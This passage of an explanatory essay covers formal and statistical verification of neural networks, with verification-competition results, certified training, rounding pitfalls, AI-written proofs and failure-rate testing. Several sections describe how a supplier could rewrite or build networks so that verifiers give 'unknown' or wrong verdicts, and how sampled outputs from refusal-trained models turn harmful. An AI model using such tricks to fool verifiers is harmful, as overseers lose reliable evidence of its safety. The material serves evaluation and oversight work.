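The linear method could not have proved y ≤ 2.5 with any choice of lines. Between −2 and 2, no straight line above ReLU is lower at any point than (z + 2)/2. Any method that replaces each unit separately with a convex region (one without dents or holes, which keeps the problem easy to solve) therefore can't prove an upper bound on y below 3.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that many existing methods approximate a single best relaxation of this type. They then computed that relaxation directly on image classifiers, using more than 22 years of processor time. Most of the gap remained, which suggests that the approximations were not its main cause.

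One way past the limit is to bound several units together. In the small network, all four cases in the table of signs satisfy y ≤ x₁ + 1, which gives the exact maximum of 2. Neither unit's line implies this inequality, because it depends on how the two sums are related. The later versions of CROWN use such inequalities, called cutting planes, but finding good ones takes time, and they don't remove the need for splitting. Mao, Zhang and Vechev later proved that relaxations covering many units at once can't be exact for every network unless the verifier divides the input region or rewrites the network.

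### The aircraft networks, then and now

Reluplex, a verifier by Katz and colleagues that extends the simplex method, was the first to prove properties of the collision-avoidance networks. It starts from an assignment of values that may violate some of the network's equations or ReLU rules, and repairs the violations one at a time. It splits a unit only after repairing it five times, because most units are expected never to need splitting.

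Reluplex solved all eight simple properties in a test with a four-hour limit, taking 93 seconds on the slowest. Of the existing alternatives, two general logic solvers solved none and two others solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three within a second but timed out on the other five, which required case splitting.

The ten properties that mattered for safety were much harder.

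| Property | Result in 2017 | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1: for a distant, much slower intruder, the "clear of conflict" score stays below a threshold | proved on 41 networks, timed out on 4 | 110 |
| 2: in similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advice | proved on 1, refuted on 35 | 23 |
| 3 and 4: with an intruder straight ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | proved on all 42 networks tested for each | 11 |
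| 5, 6, 9 and 10: consistent advice in a particular region | proved, one network each | 89 |
| 7: with a large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | timed out, one network | – |
| 8: with a large vertical separation after "weak left", the advice is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | refuted, one network | 11 |

The listed times add up to about ten days, not counting the time-outs. Property 6 alone took 50 hours.

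The 35 violations of property 2 turned out to be a problem with the property. The networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away, and Katz and colleagues report that this was later judged acceptable. People still have to decide whether the requirement a verifier checks is the right one.

The 2026 competition used the same ten properties and applied the first four to all 45 networks, making 186 questions. Three tools answered all of them within the limit of 116 seconds per question, usually in a few seconds. On property 6, PyRAT took 10.3 seconds. Some of this speed comes from graphics processors, but nnenum, which doesn't use one, answered 183 correctly.

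The new results also settle the five questions that timed out in 2017. Property 1 holds on all 45 networks, including the four where Reluplex ran out of time. Property 7 is false, and α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in 0.37 seconds. If an overseer had counted the five timeouts as passes, they would have accepted a network that sometimes advises a strong turn when the other aircraft is far above or below, and if they had counted them as failures, they would have rejected four networks that satisfy property 1.

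Verifying the ACAS Xu networks is now routine enough that MathWorks includes a worked example, *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, in its commercial software.

### What the competition measures

The competition gives the broadest public comparison of verifiers. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. In 2025, seven tools competed on 16 regular benchmarks, and an extended track had nine more. The teams chose from machines of equal cost and set their tools' parameters before seeing the final test instances. The organisers scaled the points on each benchmark so that the best tool received 100, which made 1,600 the highest possible total.

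Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN won in 2025 with 1,566.9 points. It solved 2,575 instances in the regular track, proving 1,493 properties and refuting 1,082. The runner-up, NeuralSAT, solved 2,437.

The 2026 regular track was larger, with 24 benchmarks and 3,373 instances. α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 instances (94 percent) by proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182. The table shows the 2025 entrants and the 2026 runner-up.

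| Tool | 2025 score (maximum 1,600) | 2026 score (maximum 2,400) |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,344.0 |
| Vibecheck | did not enter | 2,278.6 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,813.6 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,725.5 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,149.5 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,055.5 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 489.3 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 450.8 |

The scores don't measure progress from one year to the next, because the benchmarks changed, some tools skipped many of them, and several tools lost many points for wrong verdicts. The most surprising result is probably Vibecheck's second place. Two people at Stony Brook University made it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. It solved 3,108 instances, with no wrong verdicts recorded in the regular track, and finished ahead of tools that research groups had developed for years.

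The 94 percent figure shows what experts can do on a mixture of questions they largely chose themselves, some of them deliberately hard. It is not the chance that a verifier will succeed on a new network. The winning team proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, and participants voted on which to include in the regular track. Some designers also removed easy questions. For the CIFAR-100 image benchmark, they discarded every image that basic CROWN could verify.

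Of the 209 instances that α,β-CROWN didn't solve, 190 come from five benchmarks of image classifiers in which hundreds or thousands of inputs can change at once. It solved all 100 instances of a benchmark that encodes random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, although the networks in that benchmark closely resemble those in the hardness proofs.

Another benchmark, ReluSplitter, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more undecided units. α,β-CROWN solved all 120 instances, but PyRAT solved only 94 and SuperSimple 52. The difficulty of a proof therefore depends on how the network is written as well as on what it computes. A supplier could rewrite a network so that a verifier answers "unknown" instead of reaching a verdict. Rewriting would be less effective at hiding a violation, because a counterexample to one version also works on the other. PyRAT and SuperSimple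 both found all 24 violations that α,β-CROWN found.

### How far this is from a language model

The competition's networks range from 275 parameters (trained numbers, mostly weights) to 138 million. Some of α,β-CROWN's 2026 results show that size alone is a poor predictor of which ones a verifier can handle.

| Networks | Parameters | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft advice | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
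| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 36 of 45, all refuted |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of the questions about it allow only one pixel to change. The traffic-sign networks round their internal values to +1 or −1, and no tool proved any property of them.

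Open-weight language models reached a trillion parameters in 2025 with Moonshot's Kimi K2, about 7,000 times as many as VGG-16. The benchmark's vision transformers are a better comparison because they share language models' basic design, and Kimi K2 is more than 13 million times their size. These transformers have two or three layers, were simplified by their designers to make verification possible, and classify only about 60 percent of ordinary test images correctly. A tool called ACT answered "holds" on all 200 of their instances, but the designers warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers.

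The competition includes one language task, safeNLP, which covers medical questions and questions about whether the user is talking to a machine. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. A network with about 4,000 parameters then classifies the list, and verifiers check only this small network. To allow for rewording, the designers generate variants of a sentence and draw the smallest box that contains all the variants' lists. α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 instances, proving 418 and refuting 662.

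A proof in safeNLP covers every point in the box, but a rewording that nobody generated may fall outside it. A counterexample may be a point that doesn't correspond to any sentence. Both problems come from checking numbers instead of text, and a faster verifier wouldn't solve them. So even this success falls far short of guaranteeing what a chatbot will write.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

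Developers can also make verification easier by changing how they train the network. Ordinary training reduces the network's error on the training examples. Certified training also reduces the worst error that a bounding method can't rule out near each example. An early version, which Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe, minimises

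> κ × (error on the example) + (1 − κ) × (worst error that the interval bounds allow).

The weight κ starts at 1 and falls to 0, so the network first learns the task and then learns behavior that simple bounds can confirm. The best current methods still use intervals, the loosest bounds. Tighter bounds are probably harder to train with because they tend to change more abruptly as the weights change. Newer methods mix in errors from actual attacks or compute intervals over only part of the allowed region. These shortcuts don't weaken the final guarantee, because a separate verifier checks the finished network.

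The drawback is lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. Ladner and colleagues give figures for six recent image classifiers. The CIFAR-10 dataset has ten kinds of object, such as cats and trucks, and the TinyImageNet dataset has 200. The perturbation is the largest change allowed to each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which α,β-CROWN proved that no allowed change alters the answer.

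| Images and perturbation | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

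Good classifiers trained in the ordinary way get at least 95 percent of CIFAR-10 images right. Certified training therefore lowers accuracy by roughly ten percentage points at a perturbation of 2, and by nearly 40 at 8. That is a large loss for a modest guarantee, since a change of 8 is still hard for a person to notice. Randomized smoothing, which certifies robustness statistically, avoids some of these limits.

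The time-outs make the first two rows hard to compare. The wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but α,β-CROWN timed out on 14.3 percent of its images after 1,000 seconds each. If all of those images are robust, the wide network's true robust accuracy is 74.6 percent, against at most 72.6 percent for the standard network. The wide network may be more robust but harder to verify, so a developer who picks the network with the higher certified accuracy could be picking the less robust one.

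Progress has also been slower than the literature suggests. Most papers report a single trade-off between ordinary and certified accuracy, often tuned by hand. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos instead tuned each method automatically and compared the full range of trade-offs it could reach. Proper tuning improved many older methods, which shrank the advantage of newer ones, especially for larger perturbations. No method was best throughout, but SABR generally did best where ordinary accuracy was high, while MTL-IBP gave stronger guarantees.

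An overseer mainly has to decide whether the guarantee is worth the lost accuracy. An aircraft network has a handful of inputs and a clear specification, so it may not need special training. A medical image classifier that misses many more tumours in exchange for provable resistance to tiny pixel changes is probably a bad tradeoff, unless someone has a reason to tamper with the images.

### Proofs built from an understanding of the network

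The methods so far treat a network as a large collection of arithmetic operations and look for bounds without considering what the parts do. A proof could be much shorter if it used an explanation of how the network works. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside trained networks.

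Their networks were tiny transformers trained to pick the largest of a few numbers. The aim was to prove a minimum accuracy over all possible inputs, which allows some errors, unlike the properties above. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ possible inputs, about 17 million. The most direct proof runs the network on every input. This gives the exact accuracy, but the proof's length grows exponentially with how many numbers each input contains.

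A shorter proof can use the fact that the network pays most attention to the largest number and then copies it to the output. The proof checks how much more attention the network gives larger numbers and how reliably it copies them, then combines the worst cases, so it doesn't have to check every list. Across 102 proof strategies tried on 151 trained networks, shorter proofs generally gave weaker bounds. But among proofs of similar length, those based on a more accurate understanding of the network gave better bounds.

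Much of the loss comes from small parts of the network that the explanation doesn't cover. Suppose there are 100 unexplained terms, each between −0.01 and 0.01. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel and typically add up to no more than about 0.1. A proof that uses only these bounds has to allow for a total of 1. Interval arithmetic has the same weakness, since it also assumes every part can be at its worst at once. Understanding most of a network may therefore not be enough for a useful proof, because the unexplained remainder can use up the whole margin.

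Wu, Jaburi and colleagues later applied the approach to networks that learn to combine rearrangements of five objects. Checking their proof was three times faster than checking every input, and it guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks they trained. Earlier explanations of the same kind of network had given no useful bound, and trying to write a proof showed how incomplete they were. But checking every input was feasible here too, since there are only 14,400 pairs of rearrangements. That is impossible for a large language model, and nobody yet has an explanation complete enough to use instead.

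## How a "verified" verdict can be wrong

A "verified" verdict can be false, or true but of little use. When a sound verifier returns "holds", the property is proved for an idealized network that computes with exact real numbers, and only for a set of inputs that someone chose. The deployed network rounds almost every result and can receive inputs outside that set. The verifier is also a program and may have bugs.

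### Rounding

The main machine-learning libraries normally use 32-bit numbers, which have about seven significant digits. Manino and colleagues show how rounding can break a property with SoftSign, a function that some networks apply in their units:

> SoftSign(x) = x / (|x| + 1)

In exact arithmetic, SoftSign never falls as x rises. The table compares x = 15 with a slightly larger input.

| | x = 15 | x = 15.00000286 |
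|---|---|---|
| x + 1, exact | 16 | 16.00000286 |
| x + 1, as stored | 16 | 16.00000381 |
| SoftSign, exact | 0.9375 | 0.93750001 |
| SoftSign, as computed | 0.9375 | 0.93749994 |

The machine can store 15.00000286 but not 16.00000286, because neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are twice as far apart just above 16 as just below it. It therefore rounds the sum up, which makes the quotient too small. A verifier that assumes exact real arithmetic would certify SoftSign as monotone, even though anyone can run the counterexample.

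A drop of 0.00000006 in a credit score would harm nobody. Rounding does more damage when large numbers cancel. In 32 bits, 100,000,000 + 1 comes out as 100,000,000, so the order of the additions changes the answer:

> (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0
>
> (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

The order in which a deployed network performs its arithmetic operations depends on its processor and numerical library. ONNX, the file format that competition verifiers read, doesn't include enough detail to determine this order. Manino and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which such differences were large enough to invalidate many verifiers' proofs.

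Trained networks rarely contain numbers as extreme as these, but a dishonest supplier could add them. *No Soundness in the Real World* describes networks built to detect the order and precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier tested in the paper gave wrong verdicts on such networks.

Some verifiers, such as PyRAT, guard against their own rounding errors, usually by rounding every upper bound up and every lower bound down. This gives correct bounds on the ideal network, but a machine that rounds differently can still produce an output outside them.

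A developer can allow for this by proving the property with a margin. If a unit adds 50 terms, none larger than 1, the rounding error in 32 bits is at most about 0.00015 in any order. The error may grow in later layers, so the margin has to cover the whole network. This is realistic for a small network in 32 bits, but much harder in the 8-bit formats that some AI chips are designed to use, where neighbouring numbers differ by at least 6 percent. If a developer certifies a 32-bit model and then ships an 8-bit version to save memory, the certificate no longer applies.

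Another approach is to verify the network's code, including its rounding, with tools made for ordinary software. Manino and colleagues tested eight such tools on 912 pieces of C code, ranging from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. They already knew the right verdict for each piece. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11 percent, a wrong one on 3 percent, and none on the rest, so about one verdict in five was wrong. The tools couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time. Most had improved considerably after an earlier version of the benchmark appeared in 2023, which suggests that part of the problem was that their developers hadn't worked on neural networks.

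### Bugs in the verifier

Unlike a false alarm, a wrong "holds" verdict comes with no counterexample to test on the model, so the error may go unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample or someone already knows the correct answer.

Two benchmarks in the annual competition have known answers. SAT ReLU uses the hardness proof to encode 100 random 3-SAT formulas as networks, half of which have a solution. In SoundnessBench, every property is false, and the designers planted some counterexamples that the usual step-by-step search tends to miss. A "holds" verdict on SoundnessBench therefore almost certainly means the tool has a bug. But a tool that never answered "holds" would pass, so testing also requires a benchmark like SAT ReLU, which has both kinds of answer.

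The 2025 competition didn't use these known answers for scoring, although Kaulen and colleagues say the organisers will explore doing so. A tool lost points for a wrong "holds" only if some tool produced a valid counterexample. The penalty was 150 points, against 10 for a correct answer, so a tool could still gain on average by guessing "holds" if the guess was right more than 93.75 percent of the time, or more than 87.5 percent if other tools exposed only half of the wrong guesses.

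One entrant, SobolBox, samples inputs spread evenly across the allowed region and improves the most extreme ones by local search. If it finds no violation, it answers "holds" without proving that none exists. Its developer describes these verdicts as high-confidence but unsound.

The organisers also ran into the rounding problem when they replayed each counterexample on their own machine. Some that had violated the property on the tool's hardware no longer did, so the organisers scored the competition twice. Under zero tolerance, a counterexample counted only if it violated the property when replayed. Under the second rule, it also counted if it fell short of a violation by up to 0.000001. The table gives the number of incorrect results or missing counterexamples in the regular track.

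| Tool | Zero tolerance | Tolerance of 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |

The tools' answers were the same in both columns. The second rule accepts more counterexamples, so more properties count as false and more "holds" verdicts count as wrong. SobolBox's error count rose by 382, and the organisers' count of properties it had proved fell by the same number, from 1,122 to 740. The rise in errors also equals the fall in proved properties for the other four tools whose error counts rose.

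The increase therefore comes from borderline violations, where the output is within a millionth of the limit. Some of these properties may hold for the ideal network but fail on certain machines, so 437 is probably an overcount of SobolBox's mistakes. But a third of its apparent proofs depended on a difference that changing the processor could erase. The clean records of α,β-CROWN and nnenum are good evidence that they are reliable, but only on questions where some tool found a counterexample.

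### Proofs that a small program can check

Written-out proofs, like those for the aircraft networks, let an overseer rely on a small checking program instead of the whole verifier. Take the network from the previous section, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1. This is a complete proof that y ≤ 2.5:

| Case | In this case, y is at most | Add these limits on the inputs | Result |
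|---|---|---|---|
| First unit off | (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 | ½ × (x₁ ≤ 1) and ½ × (−x₂ ≤ 1) | y ≤ 2 |
| Both units on | 2x₁ | 2 × (x₁ ≤ 1) | y ≤ 2 |
| First on, second off | x₁ + x₂ | 1 × (x₁ ≤ 1) and 1 × (x₂ ≤ 1) | y ≤ 2 |

Finding the right cases and multipliers may take a long search. To check them, a program only has to confirm that the cases cover every possibility, that each bound in the second column is valid, and that the sums are right. It can do this in exact fractions, which removes the verifier's rounding errors. A bug in the verifier might still prevent it from finding a proof, but a correct checker would reject an invalid one.

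The main drawback of these proofs is their size. In Isac and colleagues' work on the aircraft networks, the average proof contained about 53,000 lists of multipliers even after trimming. If each list held one 8-byte number for each of the 300 units, the proof would take up about 130 megabytes, more than 2,000 times the size of the network. The verifier also has to record these steps as it searches, and the checker has to go through them all. This seems acceptable for a small network in an aircraft, but a proof for a large image classifier may be too big to store, if a verifier can find one at all.

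The competition doesn't require such proofs yet, though Kaulen and colleagues describe requiring them as a longer-term goal. Even if it did, a proof about the ideal network wouldn't cover rounding in the deployed one.

### A correct proof of the wrong property

No checker can determine whether a property was the right one to prove, and the competition's benchmarks include properties that are only distantly related to the harm that matters.

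MetaRoom, a benchmark for indoor robots, tests whether a classifier still recognises an object when the camera moves a tiny distance, such as a hundredth of a millimetre. A robot travelling at one metre per second covers that distance in ten microseconds, so a proof covers very little of its journey. The benchmark also lets each pixel vary separately within the range that the movement produces. This allows many images that no camera movement could create, so a counterexample may be an image the robot will never see.

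For traffic signs, the benchmark allows small changes to the pixels of German test images. Its largest network got 96.5 percent of German signs right, but only 88.2 percent of Belgian signs and 81.5 percent of Chinese ones. A proof about small changes to German images would not rule out the extra errors on Belgian and Chinese signs.

The safeNLP benchmark is partly motivated by an EU rule that chatbots must disclose that they aren't human when a user asks. But its small classifier only recognises the question, so the chatbot could still give a false answer even if the classifier recognised every rewording.

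Stating a property of a physical system also requires a description of how the system moves. A benchmark on drone stability replaces the drone's physics with a small ReLU network trained to imitate it, since verifiers handle ReLU networks well. A proof then shows that the controller stabilises this network, but someone still has to measure how closely the network matches a real drone.

These simplifications are fine for comparing verifiers, but they become misleading when a supplier presents the results as evidence that roads are safe or chatbots are honest. An overseer should ask the supplier to describe the allowed inputs in plain words and to give examples of dangerous inputs outside them.

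### What cheap AI-written proofs change

The main obstacle to formally verifying ordinary software used to be the labour of writing proofs, but AI has removed much of that labour. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude, working largely on its own, wrote 13 million lines of computer-checked proof in 11 days.

In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem applied the same ability to software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by running programs on huge numbers of generated inputs. The team turned those tests, which cover only the inputs tried, into formal properties stating that the code does not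 crash on any input of up to 64 megabytes.

The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the earlier tests had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

The guarantee is narrower than "123 secure libraries" because it covers only 239 entry points, the places where the tests feed in data (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). It also assumes a particular model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. OpenNET lists several risks that the guarantee excludes, including faulty hardware and errors from several threads running at once. But the proofs concern compiled code, so a compiler bug can't invalidate them. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's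 Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) gives the same reason for working on compiled code in a similar project for x86 processors.

If a reliable checker accepts 180 million lines of proof, nobody needs to read them, but people do need to read the properties and the description of the machine. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) describe AI-written proofs about the code of the messaging app Signal. About 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 technical lines that people have to trust, which is far less to review but still a lot. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to choosing properties and assumptions.

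About 38 of 290 machine-checked files that OpenAI released with its mathematics papers in October 2026 didn't state the theorem their paper claimed, according to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026). The blog post *log who watches the watchers* describes lean-zip, a compression program with proofs that its compression and decompression work correctly. The part that reads ZIP archives had no proofs, and it used a size from an untrusted file without checking it. The post also reports a memory error in the runtime of Lean, the language in which the program and its proofs are written. The error was in code that the proofs assume is correct. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, recommends replacing the label "formally verified" for software with a list of the properties proved and everything the proof assumes, which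 would also help with neural networks.

Proving properties of a model's weights may remain harder for AI than proving properties of code. Worst-case complexity alone doesn't explain the difference, since verifying arbitrary software is undecidable, which makes it harder than any coNP-complete problem. Software is often easier to verify in practice because programmers write it in parts, with a reason for each. For example, a program that reads files may check that a block of data fits in memory before copying it. A proof can establish that fact once and use it wherever it is needed. Training doesn't leave such reasons in a network's weights, so a verifier usually has to go through cases instead.

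Failures are also easier to fix in code than in a network. When a bug kept Claude from proving that a library was safe, a programmer could change a few lines and try again. A developer who finds a counterexample in a network usually has to retrain it, which may introduce new counterexamples elsewhere. AI can make finding a proof much easier, but it can't shorten a proof that has to be long, as some proofs about ReLU networks almost certainly do.

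AI-written proofs are probably most useful for the code around the model. They could show that a certificate checker has no bugs, or that the program running a network stays within a stated rounding error of the ideal version. For a chatbot, they could show that every reply passes through a safety filter before it reaches the user, but whether the filter detects dangerous help would still depend on the filter's weights.

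## Statistical certificates

No current verifier can prove that a large safety filter never lets dangerous help through, but a developer can answer a weaker question by measuring how often the filter fails on inputs drawn from a particular distribution. If that distribution matches the operating distribution (the mix of inputs the filter receives in use), the measured rate also estimates how often users will run into a failure.

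Testers produce a statistical certificate by running the model on a random sample of inputs, much as pollsters estimate a country's views from a few thousand people. They don't need to look inside the model, so the number of tests doesn't depend on how many weights it has. An aircraft network with 300 units and a language model with a trillion parameters need the same number of tests for the same claim, although each test of the language model takes far more computation.

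### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of inputs, and a tester draws n inputs independently. The chance that the model passes all n tests is

> (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ e^(−pn).

If p is 1 in 1,000 and n is 3,000, this chance is about 5 percent. A model that fails at least once in 1,000 inputs would therefore get through 3,000 tests without a failure at most 5 percent of the time. To keep the chance of such a mistake below some value a, the tester needs e^(−pn) ≤ a, which gives

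> n ≥ ln(1/a)/p.

After ln(1/a)/p tests without a failure, the tester can claim a failure rate below p with confidence 1 − a. At 95 percent confidence, a is 0.05 and ln(1/a) is about 3, so the tester needs about 3/p tests.

| Claimed failure rate | Tests without failure (95% confidence) | Time at one test per second |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 50 minutes |
| Below 1 in a million | about 3 million | 35 days |
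| Below 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | 95 years |

Raising confidence from 95 to 99.9 percent multiplies the number of tests by only 2.3, while each tenfold reduction in the claimed failure rate multiplies it by ten.

The 95 percent describes the testing procedure, not the chance that a particular model is safe. If 100 developers each submit a model that fails on exactly 1 in 1,000 inputs, about five will pass, and all of their certificates will be wrong.

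A model can fail some tests and still earn a certificate, but it then needs more of them.

| Failures allowed | Tests needed to claim a rate below 1 in 1,000 (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10,500 |
| 10 | 17,000 |

The tester has to choose a row before starting, because otherwise a developer could keep extending the test until the results looked good by chance. Allowing some failures is often worth the longer test, since the zero-failure test rejects many good models. A model that fails once in 2,000 inputs, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 percent chance of handling 3,000 inputs without a failure, but a 77 percent chance of passing the longest test in the table. A model exactly at the limit has a 5 percent chance of passing either test.

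Some verifiers have begun to use sampling too. Kaulen and colleagues describe a mode of the verifier NNV based on conformal prediction, which uses a network's outputs on sampled inputs to bound its output on a new input drawn the same way. This mode handles larger networks than NNV's other methods do, but its guarantees are only probabilistic.

### Why testing can't establish very low failure rates

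Designers of life-critical systems have traditionally aimed for a failure probability between one in ten million and one in a billion per mission. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for about ten billion hours on average before it fails, so waiting for one failure would take about 1.1 million years with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel. They doubted that anyone could afford to test more than ten copies.

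They also examined two possible shortcuts. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure rate per input fell from 98 percent after the first fix to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target, and finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. The other is to have separate teams each write a version of the program and let the versions vote. If the versions fail independently, they are very unlikely to all fail together, but confirming this independence at such low failure rates would again take far more testing than anyone can do.

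Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) by asking what an assessor should believe after a system runs without failure. An assessor who starts with no strong reason to expect high reliability should, after t hours without a failure, give the system only about an even chance of surviving another t hours. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that can be scientifically justified "relatively modest".

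These arguments concern systems that run in real time. A developer can run a small language model thousands of times in parallel, so 3 million tests are often feasible if judging the answers takes few resources. Three billion tests are probably infeasible for most developers, and testing a physical system such as a car is much harder to speed up.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the zero-failure rule to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. American drivers have about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles, so showing with 95 percent confidence that a self-driving car does no worse takes 275 million miles without a fatality. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20 percent requires recording about 96 fatalities, which at the human rate would take the fleet 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years.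 Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a similar claim about injuries would need only a few million miles without one.

The arithmetic still holds, but companies now collect most of these miles after release. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reported 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. At average American rates, that distance would involve about 98 reported injuries and 1.4 deaths, so the miles can support fairly strong conclusions about injuries but only weak ones about deaths. They also come from several versions of the software in a handful of cities, so they aren't a single test of the current version.

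In a message that Derek Jones (2025) quotes in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini says that Kalra and Paddock are right if accident-free driving is the only evidence. But carmakers always take many precautions that give some confidence in a car before it is ever driven. Another message in the discussion therefore recommends asking how much the driving adds to that earlier confidence. This seems more realistic, although the result then depends on how well the developer can justify the earlier confidence.

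### Reaching rarer failures in language models

People send language models billions of queries a day, so a failure that affects one query in a million happens thousands of times a day. Developers look for such failures by writing prompts designed to cause them, a practice called red-teaming. Red-teaming is good at finding failures to fix, but developers can't tell from the number found how often users will encounter them.

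*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates the difference with Adams's classic study of nine large IBM software products. About a third of the faults would each cause a failure once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 of those faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

**Importance sampling** makes it possible to search for failures and still estimate their rate. The tester draws risky inputs more often than they occur in use, then gives each failure a lower weight to compensate. Suppose one input in a million is of a risky type, and the model fails on half of those. The true failure rate is 1 in 2 million, so 1,000 ordinary tests would almost certainly find nothing. If the tester instead draws half of the 1,000 inputs from the risky type, about 250 of them will fail.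 Each risky input is now 500,000 times as common as in use, so each failure counts as 1/500,000. The estimate is

> 250 × (1/500,000) ÷ 1,000 = 1 in 2 million.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, applied this method to templates for school mathematics problems, in which the names and numbers vary. Failures clustered on very few inputs. On one template about juggling balls, 82 percent of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7. An algorithm that learns which values cause failures needed up to 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling for an equally precise estimate, though the reduction was sometimes less than fourfold. The method also distinguished models that look the same on ordinary benchmarks. On one template, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.025 percent of the time and Qwen2.5-Math-7B 0.061 percent.

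"Five nines" means 99.999 percent reliability, but the failure rates in these experiments were mostly between 0.1 and 0.01 percent, which is three to four nines. Kim and colleagues also left out combinations of model and template that produced too few failures to check their estimates. The results are therefore good evidence that the method saves money but weaker evidence that it works on the rarest failures.

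A language model can also give different answers to the same prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, it answered 74 percent of the requests harmfully at least once.

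To measure such small probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues made an unsafe copy of each model by adjusting its internal values so that it complied more often. They then weighted each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. Their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and about 500 were enough to measure a probability near 1 in 10,000. It requires access to the model's weights and a reliable way to judge which answers are harmful.

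All versions of importance sampling depend on having found where failures occur. In the example above, the estimate of 1 in 2 million would be badly wrong if the model also failed on a second type of input that the tester hadn't thought of. Only 500 of the tests used ordinary inputs, and 500 tests without a failure can rule out only failure rates above 0.6 percent. The zero-failure rule works without knowing where failures occur, which is why it needs so many more tests.

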